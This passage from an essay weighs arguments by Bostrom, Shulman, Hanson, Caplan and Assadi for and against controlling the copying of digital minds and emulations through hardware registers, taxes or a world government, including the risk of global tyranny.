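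The best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows which rules would be right. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that remove the wish to reverse them. A hardware register fits that advice fairly well because it would make a later limit possible without deciding now what the limit should be. A government could also abolish the register if it proved unnecessary.

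### The case against control

Hanson argued in 1994 that governments should tax copies instead of banning them. Free copying increases total wealth, so the winners could compensate the losers and leave nearly everyone better off. Even with a modest tax, the economy would grow faster than without emulations. He admitted that political systems often fail to make such deals, and he warned that especially heavy taxes on emulations, or treating them as property, might provoke a revolt.

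He also thought that delay would make the change more sudden, because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held up the emulations. If hardware prices halve every two years, a ten-year delay makes the hardware for each copy 32 times cheaper. A firm that could have started with 100 copies would start with 3,200, and human workers would have much less time to adjust. Inequality could also be worse, because the first few people scanned could fill almost every job before anyone else caught up.

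This is a good objection to a ban that is likely to fail. It is weaker against a limit that rises gradually and against controls on hardware, which would slow the build-up of cheap machines but also burden everyone who uses computers for something else. But if either kind of control suddenly collapsed, copying could surge.

Hanson's deeper disagreement with Bostrom is that he isn't sure anyone should stop the competition. In *Earth A Status Report*, he accepts that evolution will go on changing his descendants, including their values where necessary. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he fears that today's dominant culture is drifting in a harmful direction, and he thinks the most likely remedy is a competitive economy of digital minds that multiply fast enough for selection to work again. Selection would restore habits that help a population spread, but those might not include the ones Bostrom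 wants to protect.

A world government could go wrong with no outsider to correct it. Assadi reports Hanson's warning that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to "rot" with age. Rivals normally replace a firm that has decayed, but a world government would have no rivals to replace it. Caplan fears something worse, a global totalitarian state. Its citizens would have no better society abroad to look to, and its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Bostrom also acknowledges that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

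He replies that a singleton could be very limited and leave most of life alone. That would be difficult if its job were to restrict copying, because even a government with no other task would need to inspect every computer that could run a mind. A tyrant could use the same tools. With Shulman's identical police, the government could also assign a loyal officer to every resident.

Assadi therefore advises caution. He judges an effort's potential benefit by how much it changes the probability of the bad outcome. If a campaign for world government cut the chance of a disastrous evolutionary future from 21% to 19% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by three percentage points, it would do more harm than good unless tyranny were much less bad. He suspects that any such change would be small, because deliberate efforts have little influence in a world where competition determines most outcomes.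 He suggests that coordination among many powers may be more promising than a world government.

Bostrom and Shulman would put any AI police or army under the joint control of several groups in society, so that none of them could use it to seize power. This reduces the risk of tyranny, but it makes a limit on copying harder to enforce. If every group has to approve each raid on an illegal data centre, a single group that profits from copying can block every raid.
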